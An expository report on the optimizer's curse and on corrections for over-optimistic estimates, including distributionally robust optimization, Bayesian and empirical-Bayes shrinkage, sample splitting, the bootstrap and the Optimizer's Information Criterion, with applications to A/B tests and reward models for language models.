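# Distributionally robust optimization as a correction for over-optimistic reward estimates

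## Why the highest estimate is too high, and what robust optimization proposes

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing among options when the probabilities of their outcomes are unknown. It considers a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single best guess. It scores each option by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set for that option, then picks the option with the highest score. The idea goes back to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. It has since spread through operations research and finance into machine learning, and recently into the training of language models.

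Someone who compares several options on noisy data and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it appears even when every estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention the curse among the problems with ordinary optimization under uncertainty that pushed researchers towards robust methods. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue for one kind of distributionally robust optimization as a correction for the curse.

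### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value separately. The estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard error of 1. The analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate. Over many repetitions, that estimate averages 0.85, although the option is worth zero. This average difference between estimated and true value is the expected disappointment. It is proportional to the standard error, so if the standard error were 2 million dollars, the chosen option would look 1.7 million dollars too good on average.

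The bias comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate. Each option has the highest estimate a third of the time, and its error averages +0.85 in those cases and about −0.42 in the rest. Over all cases the error averages zero, which is what "unbiased" means, but the analyst reports an option's estimate only when it is the highest.

Nothing here depends on normal errors or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the general proof in one line. Write V for estimates and μ for true values, let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

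V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of w. The right side is the error for option b. The noise doesn't affect which option is b, so this error averages zero, and the error on the left must average zero or more. The bias arises because the noise helps determine which option is w.

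Real options differ in value, and this helps. Smith and Winkler spread the three true values out to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and simulated the choice again. Their published table was wrong, however. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, their own paper, traced it to an error in the simulation and printed new figures. Some rows:

| Separation Δ (in standard errors) | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of picking the best option |
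|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

In both versions, the bias shrinks as the options move apart. The analyst picks the best one more often, and the estimate of an option that would win almost regardless of noise is almost unbiased. But the curse fades more slowly in the corrected version. With options one standard error apart, the analyst picks correctly 73 percent of the time but still overstates the winner's value by 0.54, well over twice the figure in the original paper.

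Shared errors reduce this bias. Suppose two equally good options each get an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75 percent of cases, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears. For example, estimates for competing versions of one research project may all rest on the same guess about whether the technology will work. A mistake in that guess raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't affect which one is highest.

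### How the bias grows with the search

The more options there are, the more likely it is that one has a large lucky error. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the expected disappointment, in standard errors, is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values of 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. The growth slows as n increases, and going from 100 options to 200 adds only 0.24. For large n the value approaches √(2 ln n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to selecting language-model answers. At n = 100 the bound is still 3.03, compared with the exact 2.51. The growth is this slow only because the errors are normal, and searching many options is more dangerous when a few estimates can be wildly wrong.

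The overestimate also depends on the size of the errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overestimate in an automatic search. A language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores each on a small set of test items, keeps the best one if it beats the current version, and repeats. To approximate the true accuracy of the resulting instructions, Hu and Tang scored them on 600 items not used for selection. With 16 items in the selection set, the final instructions' score exceeded their accuracy on the held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Sixteen times as many items should cut the standard error to a quarter, so the drop is roughly the expected size, even though the loop reuses the same items in every generation and the simple theory assumes fresh ones.

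### Where a reward model lets the bias in

Developers who want a language model to give answers that people like cannot have a person grade every answer during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to do the grading. Its training data come from people who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Only differences affect the probability, so a single score has no meaning on its own. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model is itself a language model with a small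 extra layer that outputs the score, and training adjusts it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The developers then adjust the first model until its answers score highly, which puts them in the analyst's position. The scores are estimates from a limited number of comparisons, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) attributes the problem to treating them as the objective itself. A search for high scores finds good answers, but also answers whose scores are too high. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with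 a standard deviation of 1, the returned answer's score is 2.51 too high on average. Training searches far more widely than this. It also shifts the model towards kinds of answers that the comparisons hardly covered, and past some point true quality can fall while the score still rises (over-optimization). High accuracy on the training data does not prevent this, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about any policy optimized against a fitted model.

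### The max-min problem

To state DRO exactly, write x for an option, ξ for whatever is uncertain, and r(x, ξ) for the reward. A decision-maker who knew the true distribution P of ξ would choose the x with the highest expected reward E_P[r(x, ξ)]. In practice there is only a reference distribution P̂, usually the empirical distribution, which gives every past observation equal weight. Empirical optimization puts P̂ in the place of P and maximizes. DRO solves

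max over x of ( min over Q in 𝒜 of E_Q[r(x, ξ)] ).

𝒜 is the ambiguity set. The inner minimum is the lowest expected reward of x under any distribution in 𝒜, and DRO reports its value at the chosen x as the claimed value.

Early work defined the ambiguity set by moments, for example as all distributions with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always includes implausible ones, however much data there is. Kuhn and colleagues describe the now common alternative, which includes all distributions within a chosen distance, the radius, of P̂. At radius zero, the set contains only P̂, and DRO is the same as empirical optimization. A larger radius makes the method more cautious, and the user can shrink the radius as more data comes in.

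The uncertainty can also concern something other than a list of past observations. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sequential decisions, where the ambiguity set surrounds the estimated probabilities of moving from one state to the next. For language models, Wang and colleagues build the set from rewards. The reference is the score that the reward model gives to each possible answer, and the set contains every distribution of scores within the radius of that reference.

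Robust optimization helps against the optimizer's curse because, if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected reward over the set cannot be higher than the true expected reward. This holds for every option at once, so it also holds for whichever one the method chooses. Liu and colleagues explain that if the set contains the truth with probability 95 percent, the claimed value is no higher than the true value with at least that probability. Selection makes the highest of several unbiased estimates too high on average, but it does not weaken this guarantee. The guarantee only limits how often the claimed value is too high, and the value can still be far too low.

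In this report, the aim is to maximize rewards. Many of the papers, including those by Kuhn and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, minimize costs or losses instead. Their formulas take a minimum over options of a maximum over distributions, and the curse appears as an estimated cost that is too low. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) uses "disappointment" for the probability that the true cost exceeds the predicted cost. In this report, expected disappointment means the average size of the gap between the predicted and true values.

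### Three ways to measure the distance

The choice of distance determines which distributions count as near, and an option with two outcomes shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the option pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It succeeded in half of the past cases, so P̂ gives success a probability of 0.5. How far from P̂ is a distribution Q that gives success a probability of 0.4?

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. Here 0.1 of the mass has to move from the outcome 1 to the outcome 0, a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. If the higher outcome were 10 instead of 1, moving the same mass to 0 would give a Wasserstein distance of 1.0.

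KL divergence depends only on ratios of probabilities, not on how far apart the outcomes are. It averages the logarithm of each outcome's ratio, Q's probability divided by P̂'s, using Q's probabilities as weights: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.020. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between each ratio and 1, using P̂'s probabilities as weights: 0.5 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. For small changes like this one, KL is about half of chi-squared, and with radii scaled to match, the two give similar ambiguity sets.

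Wasserstein sets behave differently from both. If a second option succeeded in 90 percent of past cases, a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 lowers its estimate from 0.9 to 0.8, the same deduction that lowers the first option from 0.5 to 0.4. A chi-squared radius of 0.04 also lowers the first option to 0.4, but lowers the second only to 0.84. The chi-squared deduction is proportional to the standard deviation of the results, which is larger when they split evenly between success and failure than when nearly all are successes.

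Suppose the option has never failed in the data, so P̂ gives failure a probability of zero. A distribution with 10 percent failures is still at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. But its KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, because the ratio for failure divides by zero, so no finite radius is large enough to include it. Under these two measures, an option with three successes in three trials therefore gets no deduction, even though it is the kind of lucky winner that the optimizer's curse describes. Some researchers avoid this problem by swapping the two distributions in the KL formula, which gives the distribution with 10 percent failures a finite divergence of about 0.105.

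### An honest value or a better choice

DRO can change the value that the decision-maker reports for the chosen option, and it can change which option they choose. Evidence that the reported value is accurate is not evidence that the choice is better than it would have been without the correction, or vice versa.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of experiments that compare several treatments, makes the distinction precise. Suppose the best treatment is truly worth 10, but the experimenter picks another that is worth 8 and that the data put at 11. The estimate is 3 above the true value of the chosen treatment and 1 above the value of the best one. The difference between these two errors, here 2, always equals the regret, which is the value lost by picking the wrong treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, so correcting the estimate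 of 11 without changing the pick cannot reduce it. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, says more bluntly that the curse is only an over-optimistic estimate of what decisions will bring, and that it does not consist in bad decisions at all.

In Smith and Winkler's example, suppose the true values of the three options lie one standard error apart. Subtracting 0.54 from every estimate makes the winner's estimate right on average. But the order of the estimates doesn't change, so the same option wins, and the chance that it is the best one is still 73 percent. A wrong pick is worth at least 1 less than the best option, so the expected regret is at least 0.27 both before and after the subtraction. DRO does nothing more than this whenever its worst case lies equally far below every estimate, as with the Wasserstein radius of 0.1 above. The subtraction can change the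 choice only if there is an outside option whose value the decision-maker knows exactly, such as leaving things as they are. Nothing is subtracted from that value, so a new option that looked slightly better can lose to it.

The correct deduction depends on how far apart the options are. It was 0.54 here because they lay one standard error apart, but it would have been 0.85 for equal options and 0.07 for options three standard errors apart. The decision-maker does not know the separation, so choosing the correct deduction takes some luck. Subtracting 0.85 to be safe would make the claimed value 0.31 too low when the options are one standard error apart.

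Hu and Tang found that correcting the reported gain was easier than making better choices. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including a threshold from Bayesian statistics and a rule that confirms each winner on a separate half of the items. Over whole runs, none of these rules beat simply keeping whichever instructions scored higher.

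A correction can change the choice among noisy options only if it treats them differently, and the natural reason to do so is that some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of these boxes actually hold 45 coins. Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a prior mean, can move the choice to the first box. A worst-case rule also does this. It subtracts the largest possible error, about 20, from the noisy labels and nothing from the exact one, so the first box wins by 50 to 40. But the rule would make the same deduction if the box labelled 60 really held 60 coins, and the chooser would then get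 10 fewer coins.

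## Corrections from decision analysis and from randomized experiments

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler also recommend correcting for the curse with Bayesian shrinkage, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst moves each estimate towards the value expected of such an option in advance, ranks the options by their adjusted estimates, and reports the winner's adjusted estimate as its claimed value. Bayes' rule determines how far each estimate moves.

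Suppose the true values of the options scatter normally around a mean m with standard deviation τ. This distribution is the prior, and it describes what the analyst knows about an option before estimating its value. Each estimate V is the true value μ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. Once V is known, the probability of each possible μ is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

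The product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

μ̂ = m + α(V − m), with α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor α is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the analyst keeps. It is one half when the noise is as large as the spread of true values, and one fifth when the noise is twice as large.

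*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a web essay, proves that choosing the option k with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. Given the estimates, k is fixed and the expected value of μ_k is μ̂_k, by the definition of a posterior mean. The expected gap between the two is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall. Selection introduces no bias because it depends only on the estimates, which the posterior mean already conditions on. This argument does not apply to an unbiased estimate, which is right on average over many data sets for one fixed true value, whereas the analyst has one data set and does not know the true value. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

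Almost the same argument applies to the choice of k. Let j be the option that another rule picks from the same estimates. Given those estimates, the expected value of k minus that of j is μ̂_k − μ̂_j, which cannot be negative. The essay applies this to picking the highest raw estimate, but the argument holds for any rule, including a worst-case rule. If the prior and the noise model are right, no method using the same data achieves a higher average value.

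Suppose three options have true values drawn from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85, so the winning estimate averages 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20. Since α is one half, the winner's true value averages 0.60, and the expected disappointment is also 0.60. Halving every estimate lowers the average winning estimate to 0.60, which matches the average true value. Halving is also correct on average for winners with any given estimate. A winner with an estimate of 2.4 is worth 1.2 on average, and one with an estimate of 0.4 is worth 0.2. Subtracting 0.60 from every winning estimate would be correct only on average over all winners.

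Halving the estimates does not change which option is chosen. The best of the three true values averages 0.85, so the expected regret is 0.25 with or without shrinkage.

As with the boxes of coins, unequal noise can change the choice. With the same prior, suppose option A has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 1.0 with an error of 0.5. The analyst keeps half of A's estimate, or 0.75, and four fifths of B's, or 0.80, and therefore chooses B.

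### When the prior is wrong

The proof averages over true values drawn from the analyst's prior, so the guarantee fails if the real options come from a different distribution. Suppose the analyst in the three-option example thinks τ is 2 when it is 1. Then α is 0.8 and the claimed value averages 0.96, while the true value averages 0.60, so more than half of the disappointment remains. If the analyst thinks τ is 0.5, the claimed value averages 0.24, which is too low by the same amount. If the analyst has τ right but uses a prior mean of 1 instead of 0, the claimed value is 0.50 too high.

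None of these mistakes affects the choice among three equally noisy estimates, but they can change it when the noise is unequal. If the analyst uses a τ of 2 for options A and B above, A ranks above B again, 1.20 to 0.94.

The proof holds even for a very wide prior, although the posterior mean then corrects very little. As τ grows, α approaches 1 and the posterior mean approaches the raw estimate, which is biased for a winner. But according to the web essay, if the true values really are spread so widely, the options lie so far apart that noise rarely picks the wrong one. With a true τ of 10 in the three-option example, the raw winning estimate is only 0.08 too high. If an analyst instead chooses a wide prior to express ignorance, and the real options lie close together, the analyst corrects almost nothing when the curse is at its worst. According to the essay, this is probably the usual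 mistake.

Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version reduces the dependence on the prior mean by treating m itself as unknown. The analyst gives m a rough guess m₀ with standard deviation τ₀, and then lets the options themselves correct the guess. The average V̄ of n equally noisy estimates varies around m with variance (τ² + σ²)/n, so the estimates now shrink towards

w·V̄ + (1 − w)·m₀, with w = τ₀²/(τ₀² + (τ² + σ²)/n).

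Suppose the analyst expects values near 0, the three estimates are 12, 9 and 9, and α is one half. A fixed prior mean of 0 shrinks them to 6, 4.5 and 4.5. An analyst who is very unsure of m has a w close to 1 and shrinks the estimates towards their average of 10, which gives 11, 9.5 and 9.5. The analyst must still supply the spread τ.

### Learning the prior from the data

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* thought that the Bayesian correction only moves the problem elsewhere. One pointed out that the adjusted values still depend on prior estimates and assumed error sizes, so the method might hide old mistakes instead of correcting them. Another could not see which prior to use. The figures above support these objections, because the whole correction depends on α, which depends on a spread of true values that nobody has observed.

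Empirical Bayes methods answer this by estimating the prior from a collection of similar options. Across many options, the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ². The analyst knows σ² from the scatter of results within each experiment, so subtracting it leaves an estimate of τ². A result known as Tweedie's formula, which Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, take from the statistician Bradley Efron, does not even need a normal prior:

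μ̂ = V + σ² × (slope of log f at V).

Here f is the density of the estimates across all options, which the analyst can observe. Among high estimates, f has a negative slope, so the formula lowers them. If f is normal, the formula gives the same α as before.

The reply works only if there are enough comparable options. With two, Berman and colleagues subtract both squared standard errors from the squared difference between the two averages, then take half the result as the prior variance, or zero if the result is negative. When the two options are truly equal, this estimate is correctly zero about 68 percent of the time, and otherwise chance alone makes it positive. Comparing estimates, however many there are, also cannot reveal an error that they all share.

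Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a chatbot for mental-health support. In eight rounds, an automated system proposed new versions of the chatbot's instructions, and the company tested up to three of them at a time on randomly assigned users. It adopted the version with the largest measured gain in the share of users who returned the next day, provided it passed safety checks. Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4 percent, but this is probably too high because each version was selected for its measured gain.

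To correct them, Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior to all 19 versions tested, including the losers. The average gain was 1.02 percent, and the true gains had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, while a typical measurement had a standard error of 3.05. The first-round winner had a measured gain of 5.91 percent with a standard error of 5.00, so the correction kept only 12 percent of its distance from the average and reduced the gain to 1.63 percent. The fifth-round winner had a smaller measured gain of 5.12 percent, but its standard error was only 2.43, so its corrected gain was higher, at 2.56 percent. Compounding the corrected gains gives a total of 13.2 percent, less than half of the original figure, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 22.7.

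A simulation of the selection process gave 11.1 percent. This check is weaker than it looks because the simulation draws its true gains from the same fitted prior. The interval is also somewhat too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the prior, which was estimated from only 19 versions.

### Tests on repeated experiments at Meta

A company that repeats its experiments can compare a corrected estimate with a fresh measurement. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, did this at Meta, where teams launch product changes that do well in randomized tests, known as A/B tests. They were concerned that ordinary shrinkage treats a rare big success as mostly luck. Their hybrid method starts from a prior variance τ² learned from past experiments and a prior mean of zero, then gives each experiment its own prior variance, (V² + τ²)/4.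 An extreme estimate thus widens its own prior and loses less. With τ and σ both equal to 1, the deductions are:

| Estimate | Deduction, ordinary shrinkage | Deduction, hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.38 |

The hybrid deduction rises and then falls towards zero. Because each estimate helps set its own prior, the proof of zero disappointment no longer applies. In simulations with a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage is the better method, and it stays unbiased among experiments that pass a significance test. It does worse when the true effects have heavy tails, meaning that very large effects are more common than under a normal distribution. In the most extreme cases its estimates are worse than the raw ones, while the hybrid estimates remain better throughout.

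Mudd and colleagues also clarify when a Bayesian can ignore selection. If each experiment tests a different idea and the team launches those with high estimates, the posterior mean needs no further adjustment, because the launch rule depends only on the estimate and adds no information once the estimate is known. But if a team tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that came out well, it needs to adjust, because the discarded tests contain evidence about the same true effect. When a team uses two metrics to decide on a launch but analyses only one, ordinary shrinkage overcorrects in the simulations as the true effects on the two metrics become more strongly correlated.

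The real data consist of 167 experiments that Meta ran a second time on new samples. Mudd and colleagues compared each estimate from the first run with the result of the second. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12 percent lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid (21 percent lower). Noise in the second run adds error that no correction to the first can remove, so the improvement relative to the true effects is probably larger. This is good evidence that shrinkage makes claimed values more accurate. The comparison did not involve a new set of launch decisions, so it is not evidence about whether Meta would have launched better products.

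### Estimating the bias without a prior

Other corrections measure the bias itself and need no prior. The simplest is sample splitting, in which the analyst divides the data into halves A and B, picks the option that looks best in A, and reports its average in B. Because the errors in B are independent of those in A, the reported average is an unbiased estimate of that option's true value.

The choice is less reliable, however, because it uses only half of the data. Berman and colleagues calculate the expected regret as the true difference between the two treatments multiplied by the probability of picking the worse one. Suppose 100 people are divided evenly between treatments whose true averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations of individual outcomes. An experimenter who uses all the data picks the worse treatment 16 percent of the time. Using half the data raises this to 24 percent, and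 raises the expected regret from 0.032 to 0.048 standard deviations.

Cross-fitting uses the data more fully. The analyst picks a treatment using half A and evaluates it on half B, then swaps the halves and averages the two values. The experimenter can still deploy the treatment that looks best in all the data and use cross-fitting only for the reported value. In the example with 100 people, the winner's raw average is 0.048 too high, while the cross-fitted value is 0.016 too low because choices based on half the data are worse.

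The bootstrap estimates the bias without splitting the data. The analyst treats the observed data as if they were the whole population, draws many new samples from them, and picks a winner in each. For each new sample, the analyst computes how far the winner's average exceeds the same option's average in the original data. The mean of these excesses is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original winner's average without changing the choice.

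The bootstrap correction works poorly when the options are equally good, which is when the bias is largest. Two equally good options almost never have equal averages in the data, so the new samples are drawn as if the options were further apart, and the bias in them is smaller. With two exactly equal options and normal errors, the bootstrap removes only about 71 percent of the bias. Some variants draw smaller samples to make up for this, but Berman and colleagues found that these variants can overcorrect and make the claimed value too low.

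### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

Many decisions are quantities, such as how much stock to order or how to divide money among assets. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the bias for such cases as a formula. Let x* be the decision that a method would settle on with unlimited data. With n observations, the average reward that the chosen decision earns on its own data exceeds its true expected reward by approximately

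(1/n) × E[∇r(x*, ξ) · IF(ξ)].

∇r(x*, ξ), the gradient of the reward on observation ξ, is the direction in which changing the decision would raise that reward fastest. IF(ξ), the influence function, is the direction and rate at which the decision moves when ξ gets slightly more weight in the data. If giving an observation more weight moves the decision in a direction that raises the reward on that observation, the product is positive and the reward estimated from the data is too high. The criterion replaces the unknown quantities with estimates from the data and subtracts the result.

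When empirical optimization chooses a single number, the expected gap between the reward on the data and the reward on new values is approximately the variance of the reward's slope, divided by the curvature of the expected reward and by the number of observations. For example, a forecaster who has seen 20 past values of an uncertain quantity ξ, which has a variance of 100, chooses a forecast x and receives the reward −(x − ξ)². The best choice on the data is the average of the past values, which has an expected squared error of 95 on those values and 105 on new ones. The slope of the reward is 2(ξ − x), with a variance of 400, and the curvature is 2. The formula gives 400/2/20 = 10, which equals the difference between 105 and 95.

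The Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for choosing among statistical models, is a special case. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to each observation. If the model family contains the truth, the bias is the number of parameters divided by n. Over the whole data set, the correction therefore subtracts one for each parameter, which is Akaike's penalty. Iyengar and colleagues extend the idea from model fit to the reward from a decision. They also show that, in large samples, their criterion agrees closely with leave-one-out cross-validation, which recomputes the decision n times, each time omitting one observation and testing on it. Their formula requires only one optimization, but the reward must vary smoothly with the decision, so the formula does not apply directly to a choice among three separate options.

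In a simulated portfolio problem with 10 assets and 50 observations, empirical optimization made the result look 0.091 too good on average over 200 data sets. The criterion's estimate of this bias was off by 0.005, compared with 0.025 for five-fold cross-validation. Iyengar and colleagues also tried DRO with a chi-squared ambiguity set, and the average score of its portfolios on their own data was 0.089 too good, almost the same bias. A robustly chosen portfolio therefore still looks better on its own data than it really is, although the value DRO claims is the lower worst-case figure, not this average score.

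The correction did not reduce the mean squared error of the estimates. For large n, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n but the chance error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the chance error is larger. In the forecasting example with normal data, the measured error of about 95 varies by about 31 points between data sets, so removing a bias of 10 barely changes the mean squared error.

In a further portfolio simulation, the criterion did help to choose a limit on the size of the portfolio weights. Uncorrected scores identified the best limit in 6 percent of 200 trials, and the criterion did so in 65 percent. Ten-fold cross-validation reached 63 percent but took about ten times as much computation. The correction changes the choice here because the bias depends on the limit. A looser limit lets the portfolio fit more noise, so its score gets a larger deduction. For the same reason, an analyst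 can use the criterion to choose the radius in DRO, where uncorrected scores are always best at a radius of zero.

### Which correction suits which purpose

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 people, running each setting 20,000 times. They judged every method against three targets: the true value of the chosen treatment, the true value of the best treatment, and the regret. The methods they recommend for the lowest average bias and the lowest regret depend on how far apart the treatments are:

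| True difference (in standard deviations of outcomes) | To estimate the chosen treatment's value | To estimate the best treatment's value | To minimize regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

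The bottom row shows the case where a correction can do harm. When one treatment is clearly best, its estimate is almost unbiased, so splitting the data only adds noise, and shrinkage needlessly pulls the winner's estimate towards that of a worse option. With 50 people per treatment and an observed difference of 0.8, the two-treatment formula lowers the winner's average by 0.025, although the true bias at that separation is less than 0.0001. The harm is small, less than a fifth of the average's standard error. It matters more to a company that replaces its current product only if it is confident that the new version is better, because a noisier corrected estimate may lead it to reject a real improvement.

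Since nobody knows the true difference in advance, Berman and colleagues repeated the comparison with settings estimated from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests, where 82 percent of the variants had no effect. Each simulated experiment had 5,700 visitors and between 2 and 10 variants. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few variants, but shrinkage and the bootstrap caught up as the number grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few variants, and the bootstrap had the lowest with many. Picking the variant with the highest raw average gave the lowest regret throughout.

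That last result is due in large part to the design of the simulations, which divided people evenly among the treatments. This made all the averages about equally noisy, so shrinkage could hardly improve the choice. A fair test would need treatments with very different numbers of people, where a small group can have the highest average by luck and shrinkage would lower that average the most.

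## Proofs that link robust optimization, regularization and shrinkage

Bayesian shrinkage and DRO both lower high estimates. When the DRO radius is small, the size of the deduction has a known formula. With a KL or chi-squared ambiguity set, the deduction is roughly a fixed number of standard errors, so noisier estimates are lowered more. With a Wasserstein set, it depends on how steeply the reward changes with the data, which can be unrelated to noise. Either deduction equals the Bayesian one only in special cases.

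### A deduction measured in standard errors

Suppose an option earned the rewards r₁, …, rₙ in n past cases, with average r̄ and standard deviation s. The empirical distribution P̂ gives every case the weight 1/n. Any other distribution Q over the same cases gives case i the weight (1 + uᵢ)/n, where the uᵢ average zero because the weights still add up to 1. The expected reward under Q is then

r̄ + average of uᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

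The chi-squared divergence of Q from P̂ is the average of uᵢ². A radius of δ limits this average to at most δ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected reward is at least r̄ − √δ·s. The worst distribution reaches this bound with uᵢ = −√δ(rᵢ − r̄)/s, which moves weight from good results to bad ones in proportion to their distance from the average. The derivation comes from *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), which defines the divergence with an extra factor of ½, so its deduction is √(2δs²), where s² is the variance.

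At a chi-squared radius of 0.04 (without the halving), the formula gives the earlier deductions of 0.10 for an option that succeeded in half of its cases (s = 0.5) and 0.06 for one that succeeded in 90 percent (s = 0.3).

The formula is exact as long as no case gets a negative weight, which means no reward can lie more than 1/√δ standard deviations above the average. At a radius of 0.04, the limit is 5 standard deviations. An option that succeeded once in 100 cases exceeds this limit, because its single success lies about 10 standard deviations above the average. The formula gives it a worst-case success rate of −0.01, but the true worst case is zero.

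*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) shows that, for KL divergence, the worst distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to e^(−βr), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of this tilt. A small tilt lowers the expected reward by about βs² and has a KL divergence of about β²s²/2. Setting this divergence equal to the radius δ gives β = √(2δ)/s, so the deduction is again √(2δs²).

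Lam also derives the next term, which depends on skewness. This term increases the deduction for an option with rare large losses and reduces it for one with rare large gains. At a KL radius of 0.02, the deduction for the option with 90 percent successes is 0.060 using the first term alone and 0.065 using both. The exact deduction is also 0.065.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) prove in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* that the same expansion holds for every smooth divergence of this family. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the KL formula is exact at any radius if the reference distribution is normal and the reward is linear.

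The standard error of an average is s/√n. If the user sets the KL radius to ρ/n, the deduction becomes

√(2ρ) × s/√n,

which is √(2ρ) standard errors however many observations there are. A radius of 1.92/n, for example, deducts 1.96 standard errors. DRO with such a radius therefore ranks options approximately by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. For rewards that lie within a range of width M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the true deduction falls short of the formula by at most 2Mρ/n, which shrinks faster than the deduction itself.

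In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) argues for this kind of deduction over a single safety margin for all options. A single margin has to be wide enough for the most variable option, so it is wider than necessary for options whose results hardly vary. An analyst with three options could subtract the standard errors by hand. But when the decision is a quantity, or a long list of quantities, the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation can have many local optima, and a search may stop at a poor one. The main practical reason to compute the deduction through DRO is that the worst-case expected reward avoids this problem whenever the reward itself is concave in the decision.

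### When the radius does not match the noise

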